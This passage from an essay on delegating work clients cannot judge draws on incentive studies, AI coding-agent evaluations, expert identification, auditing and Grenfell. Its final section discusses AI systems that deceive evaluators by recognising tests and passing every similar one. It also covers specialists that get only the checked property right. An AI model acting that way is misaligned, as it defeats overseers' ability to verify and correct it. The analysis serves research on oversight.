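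This is still the clearest case of neglect in the literature. The pay changed, the workers didn't know about the inspectors, and quality fell among people who had recently done better work.

### Teachers and two kinds of exam

Holmstrom and Milgrom used the American argument about paying teachers for test scores as their example, and a field trial in Kenya later tested this kind of incentive. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a programme that rewarded primary school teachers according to their students' exam results, in schools chosen at random. The study also covered exams that had no connection with the rewards and recorded what teachers did.

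Scores rose on the exams linked to the rewards but not on the unrelated ones. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions but did not come to school more often or set more homework. According to J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, the pattern of gains suggests that students crammed or got better at handling multiple-choice questions, and did not know more overall. Glewwe and colleagues found that the students lost their advantage after the programme ended.

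The programme's designers had foreseen that a school could cheat by letting weak students drop out to raise its average, so the formula gave a low score to every student who missed the exam. Schools responded by getting more of their enrolled students to take the exam, which the formula counted, but the dropout rate did not change.

The trial doesn't show that students lost anything. Their scores on the unrelated exams neither rose nor fell, and no exam measured curiosity or creative thinking. Teachers may have made time for the extra preparation by cutting back on something other than teaching. Fading gains alone are also weak evidence of cramming, because students forget things they understood too. The comparison between the two kinds of exam, which students took while the programme was still running, is stronger evidence.

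### Nursing homes and public scores

Public scores can work like a bonus, since a nursing home that scores well may attract more residents. In 2002 the US government launched a website, Nursing Home Compare, which published scores for some aspects of care but not others. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, compared the reported and unreported aspects before and after the launch. The reported scores improved and the unreported ones got worse. She found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into care, so they had probably moved effort from the unreported aspects to the reported ones. Demand for places also began to follow the published scores, which gave homes a reason to make that shift.

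In a separate paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit homes shifted towards the published aspects as much as for-profit homes did. This fits Wentworth's argument that neglect doesn't require greed. A conscientious manager who sees a poor public score for pain relief will naturally try to improve pain relief, which takes hours away from other work.

Ownership may still affect how good the unseen care is to begin with. *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren, 2012) compared nursing homes in Minnesota, where homes do not compete on price. For-profit homes provided worse quality on several measures, especially those that residents and their families could observe least. This fits the prediction that firms save money where customers can't see it. But different kinds of home may attract different residents,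 and no change occurred during the study that would show how a home responds to one.

Other research on the same website is less clear-cut. *Does Information Matter?*, which uses the earlier release of the scores in a few pilot states, found that publishing them generally had no effect on quality or demand, although homes that faced more competition improved more. If few families chose a home by its scores, most homes had little reason to shift their effort.

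Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care*, studied patients who enter a nursing home to recover after a hospital stay. They used small homes, whose scores the government did not publish, as a comparison group. Two of the three published measures improved. The unpublished measure, the rate of potentially preventable returns to hospital, did not improve overall. This is a weaker result than the decline Lu found.

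Two members of the same group had found more encouraging results with a wider set of unpublished measures. On average, care on these measures improved after the launch. It improved most in homes whose published scores were high or rising, but stayed the same or got worse in low-scoring homes.

A specialist can improve the measured part of a job in ways that also help the rest. A nurse who turns a bedridden resident to prevent pressure sores has a chance to notice a fever. The multitask model allows for tasks that help each other. The effect on unmeasured care also depends on whether a nursing home adds resources or only moves them. Suppose a home has 1,000 hours of nursing a week and spends 600 on care covered by published measures and 400 on the rest. If it moves 60 hours to the published care, the rest loses 15% of its time. If it instead hires nurses for another 100 hours and gives 80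 of them to the published care, the rest gains 5%.

This could explain why the stronger homes improved on both and the weaker ones didn't, since a home with money and good managers can add hours while a struggling one can only move existing ones. But a good new manager would also improve both kinds of care even without the website, and the correlation can't separate the two explanations. The published scores also come from assessments by each home's own staff, so some of the improvement may reflect changes in how they filled in the forms.

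On balance, the nursing-home research supports the multitask model better than a general rule that makers neglect whatever nobody checks. Unmeasured care got worse in some homes and better in others. A client would do well to find out where the extra effort will come from before publishing a score or offering a bonus.

### Code that passes its tests

Software offers a similar comparison, because programmers often check code with automated tests that run it on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. The tests are easy to repeat, so developers of AI systems use them to train and score *coding agents*, which write and run code with little human help. People who maintain software care about much more, such as whether the next programmer can understand a change.

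METR's *Research Update* (2025) is an early comparison of test results with human review. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 38% of the agent's attempts passed the original human programmers' tests, which it never saw. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to use.

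Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one still got the central function wrong. The attempts that failed the tests had most of these faults about as often. METR could therefore infer little about the rest of the work from whether an attempt passed, although four attempts is a very small sample. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair an attempt that had passed, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original programmers to do the tasks themselves. These rough estimates suggest that flawed work can still save the client time, as Shah's side of the argument requires.

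METR's next comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used better judges. Four people who maintain open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program's code that maintainers *merge* if they accept them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems with automated tests. The reviewers didn't know which changes came from people and which from AI.

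The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this correction, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed. Their reasons ranged from untidy code to changes that broke something else or failed to fix the problem.

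METR does not treat this as a limit on what the models can do, because each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. The newest models in the comparison were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both from 2025, and later ones may do better. The Anthropic models also give some evidence against steady neglect of what is not checked. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which the automated tests don't score. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but the result depended on which models METR included.

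The tests may also reject a solution that works, because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out, programmers write them to confirm one particular change. METR found only one such case among the 27 problems it looked at, but the sample was small.

Most of the faults in these two comparisons were visible to any competent person who read the code. A more laborious check caught them after an easier one had missed them. A client who can pay for a maintainer's time can get them fixed, so they matter less to Wentworth's argument than faults a reader is also likely to miss.

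### Code that works and is insecure

Security is closer to a hidden property. A program with a serious security flaw can work perfectly for every honest user, so the client may not discover the flaw by using the program. Researchers can detect some of these flaws by writing a second set of tests that try to exploit known kinds of weakness.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) reports such tests for six leading models on programming jobs of three sizes. The models produced working code between 73.6% and 91.3% of the time. The best model's code was both working and secure only 25.1% of the time, and was both at all three sizes in 12% of the scenarios. Giving a model more turns did not make its code more secure. The models almost never handled weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. For example, a request for a clinic's booking system might omit the rule that receptionists should not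 be able to read doctors' notes.

Another test from October 2026 produced much higher figures. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the recent model Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, running five separate sessions per task under each of two instructions. The first instruction was to check that the code worked as specified. The second was to write code that was both working and secure, with no particular kind of weakness named.

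| Instruction | Working | Secure | Both | Both, in at least one of five sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it work | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| Make it work and make it secure | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% | 91.7% |

Neither 25% nor 87% can be taken as the general rate at which AI writes insecure code, because the tasks, models and security tests all differed. In both sets of results, ordinary tests missed security holes. Under the first instruction, six of the 48 tasks had no session that produced working and secure code, even though the agent had checked its work each time.

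The second row resembles the case of the teacher in the multitask model. When the researchers also asked for security, security rose by about 4 points and the share of working programs fell by about 5. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose by only about one point. With 240 sessions under each instruction, the first two changes amount to ten or so sessions each, so the trade-off may be smaller or larger than it looks.

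### Twice as many changes

Tests on set tasks don't show what happens in a company that relies on AI for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. This is almost exactly the situation Goodhart's law describes, in which a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

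The company reached its goal in ten months, and the researchers found little sign of cheating. Developers could have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, but the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of pull requests also rose when each developer began to use AI, and changed only slightly when the target was announced. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

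| | Earlier in the study | By its end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged, developers were no more likely to start fixing a bug in the same project than to start adding a feature. These results are good evidence that such rapid use of AI did not cause a sudden collapse in quality or other obvious failures.

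These rates can miss hidden defects. The merge rate measures whether changes pass review, and review had become lighter, which would keep the rate up even if the code got worse. A change is reverted only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. The follow-up count leaves out bugs that appear after the first two weeks or that a different developer fixes.

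Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month. Ten of them break something immediately and get reverted, and another 20 contain a security hole that nobody will find for a year. The company then triples its output, and the share of changes with a hidden hole also triples, from 2% to 6%. If 1% of changes still break something immediately, the company will revert 30 changes a month and its revert rate will stay at 1%, but it will add 180 security holes a month instead of 20.

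These numbers are invented, and He and colleagues give no reason to think that security got worse. They acknowledge that they didn't measure defects, incidents or how hard the code is to maintain. They also found that bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, while new features grew by a factor of 2.1. They had no records of which bug each fix addressed, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

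The clearest change was in reviewing. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment. Reviewers together did more work, though the company's output grew faster, so it would be unfair to call this laziness. If 39% of pull requests received a written comment before, and 21% of about three times as many did later, the total number with comments rose by around two-thirds.

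Other projects show a similar decline, though not everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. A human other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and this rate held steady. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor similar weight, so a few heavy users probably account for much of it. Among the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Changes from people with little previous stake in the code went through faster and with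 less scrutiny than those from core members.

A lower review rate makes revert rates harder to interpret, because the people who would have noticed a fault are looking at a smaller share of the code. It doesn't prove that the code is worse.

### Unwilling or unable

A specialist may do poor work on an unchecked property because they have no reason to do better, even though they could, or because they lack the skill. The work looks the same to the client either way, but the remedies differ. Better pay, a direct request or an occasional inspection may fix neglect. If the specialist lacks the skill, none of these will help, and the client needs to find someone else or pay for training.

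A study can tell the two apart if the specialist's reward or the client's request changes while the specialist stays the same. The factory experiment does this best. Workers don't lose the skill to make a sound item when a bonus is introduced, so the fall in quality among flat-wage workers must have come from the bonus. Lu's result supports the same conclusion, because homes had provided better unreported care before the launch. It is weaker evidence, since staff and residents change over the years and the government didn't choose at random which aspects to publish.

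In Kenya, lack of skill could explain why the unrelated exam scores stayed flat, since teachers may not have known how to raise their students' general understanding. Attendance is the most useful evidence because coming to school more often takes no special teaching skill, yet teachers didn't do it when offered the rewards. The Minnesota comparison can't separate neglect from lack of skill. A for-profit home may provide worse unseen care to save money, or because its staff are less experienced.

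METR's comparisons have the same limitation. They show that agents produced code that maintainers would reject, but METR did not vary the instructions to find out whether the agents could have done better. The trial of Claude Code did vary them. With the first instruction, 12.9% of the code was insecure, and a general request for security lowered that by 4.1 points, or about a third. The agent could fix this third but had not done so unprompted. The remaining two-thirds may reflect a lack of skill or an instruction that was too vague. Another set of sessions that named the relevant weakness would help to distinguish these explanations. If the agent then wrote secure code, it would have lacked the knowledge of what to look for, and the client could supply that only by having it too.

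The distinction is also less clear for AI systems than for factory workers, because rewards during training shape an agent's skills. METR raised the possibility in 2025 that training on automatically scored tasks would make AI systems better at those tasks than at work that only a person can judge. An agent trained this way might write poor documentation even when the client asks for good documentation, because its training never rewarded it. The client would experience the developer's neglect as the agent's lack of skill. METR also noted that other AI systems might learn to judge such work well enough to reward it in training, which could close the gap.

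The unstated policies in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* fit neither explanation. Even a capable and willing programmer can't know who should be allowed to read the doctors' notes at a particular clinic without being told, although a good one would ask. In those cases the client has the knowledge but may not realise that the programmer needs it.

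## Can the client borrow someone else's expertise?

A clinic that can't tell whether its new booking system is secure could pay a security firm to try to break into it. But the clinic would then have to judge the firm, and a bad firm might run a few automatic scans, find nothing and send a reassuring report. A checker helps only if the client can judge the checker more easily than the work. Philosophers have asked what evidence a layperson can have about an expert, and economists have tested rules that give sellers and auditors a reason to be honest.

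### Evidence about the expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who has no confidence in their own opinion on a subject and hears two experts disagree about it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that the experts' training gives them a large advantage over a layperson who tries to settle the question directly. Goldman therefore asks how the layperson could decide which expert is more reliable, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their credentials, their interests, how many other experts agree with them, and their past record.

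An expert's arguments are hard for a layperson to judge because most of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that a layperson can't tell whether they are true. But a layperson can still follow the debate, and if one expert answers every point while the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman thinks this is reasonable evidence but easy to misread. Quick, smooth answers may come from someone who has thought about the objections before, or from a witness coached by a lawyer.

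A degree or a licence is evidence that established experts once found someone competent. American courts have also relied on experts' opinions of each other. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test for scientific testimony was whether its method was generally accepted in its field. Such opinions help only if the field is sound. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who doubted that mental health practitioners had much expertise despite their credentials.

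An expert's interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because companies may also have chosen to sponsor studies of drugs that already looked promising. Knowing experts' interests helps less when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field exaggerates its results to attract funding, which outsiders will have trouble noticing.

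### What a second opinion adds

The number of experts who agree can mislead a layperson, though it seems like the easiest evidence to use. Goldman argues that a guru with a thousand obedient followers is still only one source, and he shows this with a formula for how much a second opinion should change the layperson's mind.

Let *H* be the claim that the clinic's software is secure, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two reviewers each concluding that it is. The strength of their combined evidence is

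P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)].

The first bracket is the evidence from the first reviewer alone, and the second is what the second reviewer adds. If the second reviewer is as likely to agree with the first when the software is insecure as when it is secure, the second bracket equals 1 and the extra opinion adds no evidence. This holds even if the second reviewer agrees only 40% of the time.

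In a made-up example, the clinic initially thinks the software has a 50% chance of being secure. The first reviewer approves 80% of secure programs and 20% of insecure ones, so the first bracket is 4.

| Second reviewer | Second bracket | Chance the software is secure if both approve |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first reviewer's conclusion | 1 | 80% |
| Reads the first report, then looks for gaps (agrees 90% of the time if the software is secure, 60% if not) | 1.5 | 86% |
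| Equally skilled and works independently | 4 | 94% |

Ten reviewers who copied the first would still leave the clinic at 80%. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group who take their views from each other. He also thinks complete independence is rare, because people in the same field tend to learn from the same sources.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument, and thinks the formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers may have some skill in choosing whom to follow. If ten good engineers each looked for a security reviewer and all chose the same one, their choices would be evidence about that reviewer, even if none of them had read the code.

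A client who doesn't know the subject can still help keep the reviews independent. The clinic could hire the second reviewer without showing them the first report and ask both reviewers how they reached their conclusions, though this costs more than a quick second signature.

### Track records

Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of the five. He argues that a layperson who can't judge an expert's current answer can still judge some earlier ones, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check later. Few people could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who is right about many eclipses must know something that other people don't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine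 that works.

Once laypeople have confirmed that a few experts are good, they can extend some of that trust to the people those experts train or recommend. Goldman admits that a layperson will only occasionally know the records of the experts who disagree. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right. Goldman calls his overall conclusion "decidedly mixed".

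The records also have to cover the property the client cares about. Goldman's examples of success that a layperson can recognise include repairing a car or an air-conditioning system. The owner can see that the car runs again, but not whether it needed new brake shoes. A garage with thousands of satisfied customers has shown that it can fix cars, but it may have done unnecessary work on half of them.

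A track record can also come too late. When Louis XV was dying of smallpox, Jesty's record consisted of three people who had so far avoided the disease.

### Fields without a plain test

Goldman's method works best in fields that Nguyen calls *obvious* in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, where an ordinary adult can recognise results as successes or failures. Anyone can test a self-proclaimed expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing to a target. Most people can't assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash. This gives them a reason to trust the field as a whole, and therefore its licences and peer review.

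Other fields are *subtle*: it takes an expert to tell good results from bad. Nguyen says he couldn't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated rubbish. A subtle field may still have links to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, for example, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such links a *cognitive island*, where people need expertise to recognise expertise. He suggests morality and art appreciation as likely cases, but doesn't try to prove that any particular field is one.

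Most fields probably lie in between. Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive swamp* if outsiders could test it in principle but the tests are obscure and the links hard to follow. He gives high-end finance before the mortgage crash as a possible example. The philosopher Elijah Millgram goes further and argues that every academic discipline is at least subtle. A dean who has to approve a new professor in another field can't judge the candidate's work and relies on the department. The department may just count the candidate's publications, which leaves the judgement to the journals' reviewers.

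Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful even on an island. A more pessimistic view holds that it is useless there because novices can't identify experts and experts don't need advice, but most people who want advice are somewhere between the two. They may know enough to recognise a good argument but not enough to have thought of it. Nguyen describes an academic adviser who keeps challenging his considered opinions. On reflection, he usually decides that the adviser's arguments are better, and his own earlier views start to look naive. He can therefore recognise, using only his own judgement, that the adviser knows more than he does.

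This depends on his judgement already being roughly right. If it is badly wrong, he will choose advisers who share his mistakes, and their agreement will make him more confident. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. It can happen even when everyone is diligent and honest. In other fields, which Nguyen calls the mainland, a crash or a failed repair would eventually expose the mistake, but an island has no such outside check.

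The argument makes Wentworth's advice to learn the subject look both better and riskier. A client who knows a little can find people who know more and learn from them. But a client who starts with the wrong ideas about, say, software security may hire a reviewer because the reviewer repeats those ideas. Wentworth also recommends practising on small jobs with visible results, which provides some protection where such jobs exist.

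Nguyen adds that even if one client finds a good expert on an island, people with different starting views will choose different experts. They will have no neutral way to agree on who is qualified, so they can't use an expert to settle their dispute. This matters for contracts and regulation. For example, a contract that makes payment depend on an inspector's approval works only if both sides accept the inspector.

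For most products, these questions are more useful when asked about each property than about the whole field. A field's visible successes are evidence of its expertise only on properties where failure would have been visible. The small number of crashes, for example, is good evidence that aeronautical engineers can make planes safe, but a passenger can't infer from it whether planes could be much better in other ways, as Wentworth suspects.

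### Protecting buyers who can't judge

In the evidence so far, the client has to decide whom to believe, which is hard for a layperson. A client might do better with a rule that makes the specialist behave well. Dulleck et al. compared four possible protections in a laboratory market with 936 university students.

Each group had four buyers and four sellers, who played 16 rounds. In every round, each buyer had an even chance of needing a minor or a major treatment, and only a seller who agreed to treat them found out which. A treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer if it solved the problem and nothing otherwise. The minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and the major one 6. Sellers posted their prices first, and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

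The researchers tested all 16 combinations of four protections. Liability ruled out undertreatment, verifiability ruled out overcharging, reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let buyers choose among all four sellers.

Without any of these, theory predicts that the market will collapse, because sellers will provide only the minor treatment and charge for the major one. The minor treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 points on average to a buyer. A buyer who can get 1.6 by staying out will pay at most 3.4, which means a price of 3 because prices had to be whole numbers. At that price, the seller would make 1 point after costs and would do better not to trade. In theory, either liability or verifiability would be enough to fully prevent the collapse.

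In the experiment, liability worked but verifiability mostly didn't. The table shows the share of possible gains from trade that each market achieved, counting only gains above what people would have received by staying out of the market.

| | No reputation or competition | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither liability nor verifiability | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
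| Verifiability only | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability only | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Verifiability failed because sellers chose the wrong prices. They should have charged 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one, which would have earned them 4 points either way. Only about 4% of their price lists had equal margins. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which gave sellers a reason to undertreat because they earned 4 points on a minor treatment but only 2 on a major one. Without reputation or competition, sellers undertreated 60% of the buyers who needed the major treatment. These prices may have looked fair because they would have divided the gains equally if sellers had always provided the right treatment.

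The buyers could have worked this out, since everyone knew the costs and the odds. Half of them traded anyway in a typical round, and they earned an average of 1.06 points, less than they would have got by staying out. They learned slowly from experience. They traded in the next round 57% of the time after a successful treatment, and still 32% of the time after being undertreated. This is a problem for the theory in which informed customers avoid garages with uneven margins, because a buyer may know all the relevant facts and still not see what the seller has an incentive to do.

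Competition lowered prices by about two points and greatly increased trade. Without liability or verifiability, it did not make the market more efficient, because buyers paid less for treatments that often failed. Reputation also helped little overall, although it reduced overcharging when buyers had neither legal protection. Buyers knew only how a seller had treated them, not how the seller had treated others. But Dulleck et al. cite an earlier experiment, on goods whose quality buyers discover after purchase, in which seeing every seller's full record worked no better than remembering one's own dealings. Reputation did improve efficiency in that experiment, as one would expect when buyers can recognise bad quality.

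Sellers were also more honest than the theory assumes. Even with no protections and no penalty for cheating, about a quarter of them provided the right treatment in every round.

Liability did not stop overcharging. When it was the only protection, sellers who had provided the minor treatment and could bill for the major one did so about three-quarters of the time. Buyers still earned much more than they did without liability, an average of 2.12 points compared with 1.00, because the treatment always worked. When competition was added, they earned an average of 4.56.

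These results show the effect of perfect liability, because the software had data on which treatment each buyer needed and didn't allow sellers to provide less. Outside the laboratory, some sellers would risk a lawsuit, and others would go out of business before the buyer filed a claim.

### Auditors and the firms that pay them

Inspectors can check work that the client can't, but the specialist often chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in which some plants neither chose nor paid their auditors, and other people re-checked the auditors' readings.

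Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The reform made their reports more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants they falsely reported as meeting the standards. Plants whose auditors worked under the new rules also cut their pollution, which matters more than the better reports because it improves the air residents breathe. The cut also suggests that at least some plants had known how to pollute less but hadn't bothered while a false report was easy to get.

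The reform made several changes at once, so we can't tell from the overall result how much each one contributed. Auditors have less reason to lie when they no longer depend on the plant for work, and expecting a re-check also encourages them to be accurate. Either change alone might have had a smaller effect.

Random re-checks are attractive because they may need to cover only a small part of the work. Suppose an auditor earns an extra $500 from each false report, and the regulator re-checks one report in ten. If an auditor who is caught loses the $500 and also pays a $4,500 fine, lying breaks even on average, since 0.9 × $500 equals 0.1 × $4,500. A larger fine makes lying unprofitable on average.

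The regulator can see that two readings of the same chimney are far apart without understanding how the instruments work. This partly answers the objection that every checker needs another checker. But comparing readings has the same weakness that Goldman found in counting experts. If both auditors use the same badly calibrated instrument, or the plant warns its staff before each visit, the readings will agree and the regulator will learn nothing from them.

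### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with panels of thin aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The foam insulation behind the panels was also combustible. The public inquiry's Phase 2 report, published in 2024, found that manufacturers had misled the market about how their products performed in fires.

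Arconic, which made the panels, sold them in a flat form that builders riveted to the wall and a folded form called a cassette. Its own tests had shown that cassettes, which the builders used at Grenfell, performed much worse in fire. Arconic didn't give those results to the British Board of Agrément, a private body that certifies building products, and the board's certificate led readers to think that the panels met a fire standard designers commonly looked for.

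Celotex, which made most of the insulation at Grenfell, had it tested as part of a complete wall. The test wall included fire-resistant boards in critical places, but the test report did not mention them. Celotex then marketed the insulation for tall buildings. Even an honestly obtained pass would have applied only to the combination of materials tested, and the wall at Grenfell had different panels.

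The inquiry criticised the architect, the contractors and the council's building inspectors, who could all have asked harder questions. It found that the firms on the project tended to assume that checking the wall's fire safety was somebody else's job. Residents saw that several professional bodies had apparently approved the building. By Goldman's formula, though, many of these approvals added little evidence of safety, because they relied on the same incomplete information from the manufacturers.

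The case differs from Gujarat in that people had partly measured the dangerous property, but the results that would have warned the builders didn't reach them. An independent laboratory could have bought the panels from an ordinary supplier and tested them in the form and combination planned for the tower, without the manufacturers' cooperation. The tenants wouldn't have needed to understand the chemistry of polyethylene, as long as someone they could trust had arranged the test and published the result.

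### What someone has to be able to measure

Random re-checks, independent pay and liability can each protect a client who knows little about the work, but only if someone can measure something about it.

A re-check requires a measurement that a second person can repeat and a property that lasts until they do. A wall panel is easier to re-check later than the smoke from a chimney on one particular afternoon. The client can save money by testing only a sample, but a re-check can't show how a chair will affect the buyer's back in ten years. Re-checking also misses faults that neither checker knows how to find.

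Paying a checker the same amount whatever the findings removes one reason to lie, but it doesn't make the checker more skilled. If the clinic pays a security firm a fixed fee, the firm has no reason to hide a weakness, but it also earns nothing by looking harder. Someone still has to be able to tell a thorough search from a lazy one. Who pays also matters, because an agency that wants good news can corrupt an auditor as easily as a factory can.

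Liability delays the measurement until the client can see whether the product failed. This suits the buyers in the laboratory market, who always found out if a treatment hadn't worked. It helps much less when a client buys brake shoes they didn't need, because the shoes work perfectly. Liability also requires that someone can trace the harm to its cause, and that the specialist or an insurer has enough money to pay for the harm.

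A client can sometimes create a track record without waiting for a failure. The clinic could pay one security expert to hide ten known weaknesses in a copy of its booking system, then ask competing firms to find them. It could then compare the firms just by counting how many weaknesses each one found. A firm that found nine would have shown skill, though only at finding the kinds of weakness the first expert knew how to plant.

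## When failure cannot be undone

Planting known weaknesses lets a clinic compare security firms before anyone gets hurt. More often, clients find hidden defects by using the product. That works well for canned tuna, because the buyer loses little from a bad tin, but it is a much worse way to find defects in a dam, and some failures would leave no one alive to learn from them.

### One hidden property

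Wentworth had this last kind of failure in mind when he argued, in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, that a single hidden property could rule out leaving AI safety work to AI. If a system will kill everyone unless it has a certain property, and people can't tell whether it does, they can't safely outsource the work of making it safe, no matter how many of its other properties they can check.

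But work may still have a property that people can't check. Airline passengers can't inspect the bolts that hold the engines on, but the bolts are nearly always sound. The fact that people couldn't rule out a disaster by inspection doesn't establish how likely the disaster is.

The property also has to be necessary. One commenter thought a project could survive bugs that slipped past a reviewer if its designers had made the whole system tolerant of errors. For example, a ship with two pumps can stay afloat when one is faulty. Backups offer less protection against a system that is trying to deceive people, since it may look for a way around them too.

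Mark replied that people can detect some forms of deception, so developers could reject the systems that show them. Another participant called this a terrifying bet, because the evidence might look "quite rosy right up until it dramatically fails". The example was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that intelligent investors thought was an excellent investment until it collapsed in 2022.

How much repeated testing helps depends on the kind of deception. Suppose that 20% of systems are deceptive, and that a test catches 90% of those and never flags an honest one. A system that passes has a 2.4% chance of being deceptive. If a second, independent test also catches 90%, a system that passes both has only a 0.25% chance. But if the deceptive systems passed the first test because they can tell when people are testing them, they will pass every similar test, and the chance will still be 2.4% after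 a hundred passes. Developers who see a perfect record can't tell from it which of these cases they are in.

The participant who mentioned FTX also expected selection to stop working altogether above some level of capability. Above that level, the reasoning that served a system's goals would tend to keep people from understanding it, even if the system was unaware of this. The thread contains no evidence about where that level might be, so Mark's side could reasonably doubt this prediction.

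Another commenter objected that a sensible client doesn't need to trust the specialist. A client who knows the specialist might be dishonest can hand over only tasks that are easy to check, and act on the results only when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. The commenter also noted that this could go wrong, because the client might be predictably overconfident. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as a success would do good. Going ahead makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 1,000. A client who believes it is 1 in 2,000 when it is really 1 in 500 will go ahead and do more harm than good on average, and will probably see hundreds of successes before the first disaster.

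### Three properties at 90%

A product may depend on several hidden properties. Suppose there are three, each with a 90% chance of holding, and the product fails disastrously unless all three do. If they are independent, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

In practice, faults often have a common cause, such as a careless specialist. Suppose four specialists in five are careful and get each property right 99% of the time, while the fifth gets each one right only 54% of the time. Each property still has a 90% chance overall, but faults now tend to occur together:

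| How the faults are related | Chance that all three properties hold | Chance that the other two hold if the first is sound | Chance that the other two hold if the first is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never occur together | 70% | 78% | 100% |
| Independent | 73% | 81% | 81% |
| Share a cause, as above | 81% | 90% | 35% |
| Always occur together | 90% | 100% | 0% |

Correlation between the properties helps the client here because it raises the chance of success and makes a check on one property informative about the others. If the client finds a way to test the first property and it fails, the client should trust the rest of the work much less. This supports Mark's approach unless the specialist knows which property the client will test, since a dishonest specialist can then get that one right and neglect the other two.

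Correlation has the opposite effect when the three properties are backups for each other, so the product needs only one of them. Three independent backups, each 90% reliable, all fail together 0.1% of the time. With the careless specialist, they all fail about 1.9% of the time, and if faults always occur together, 10% of the time. An engineer who multiplies the failure rates of three pumps to estimate how often all three fail will get a number that is far too low if the pumps share a power cable.

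### Delegating, doing the work oneself and waiting

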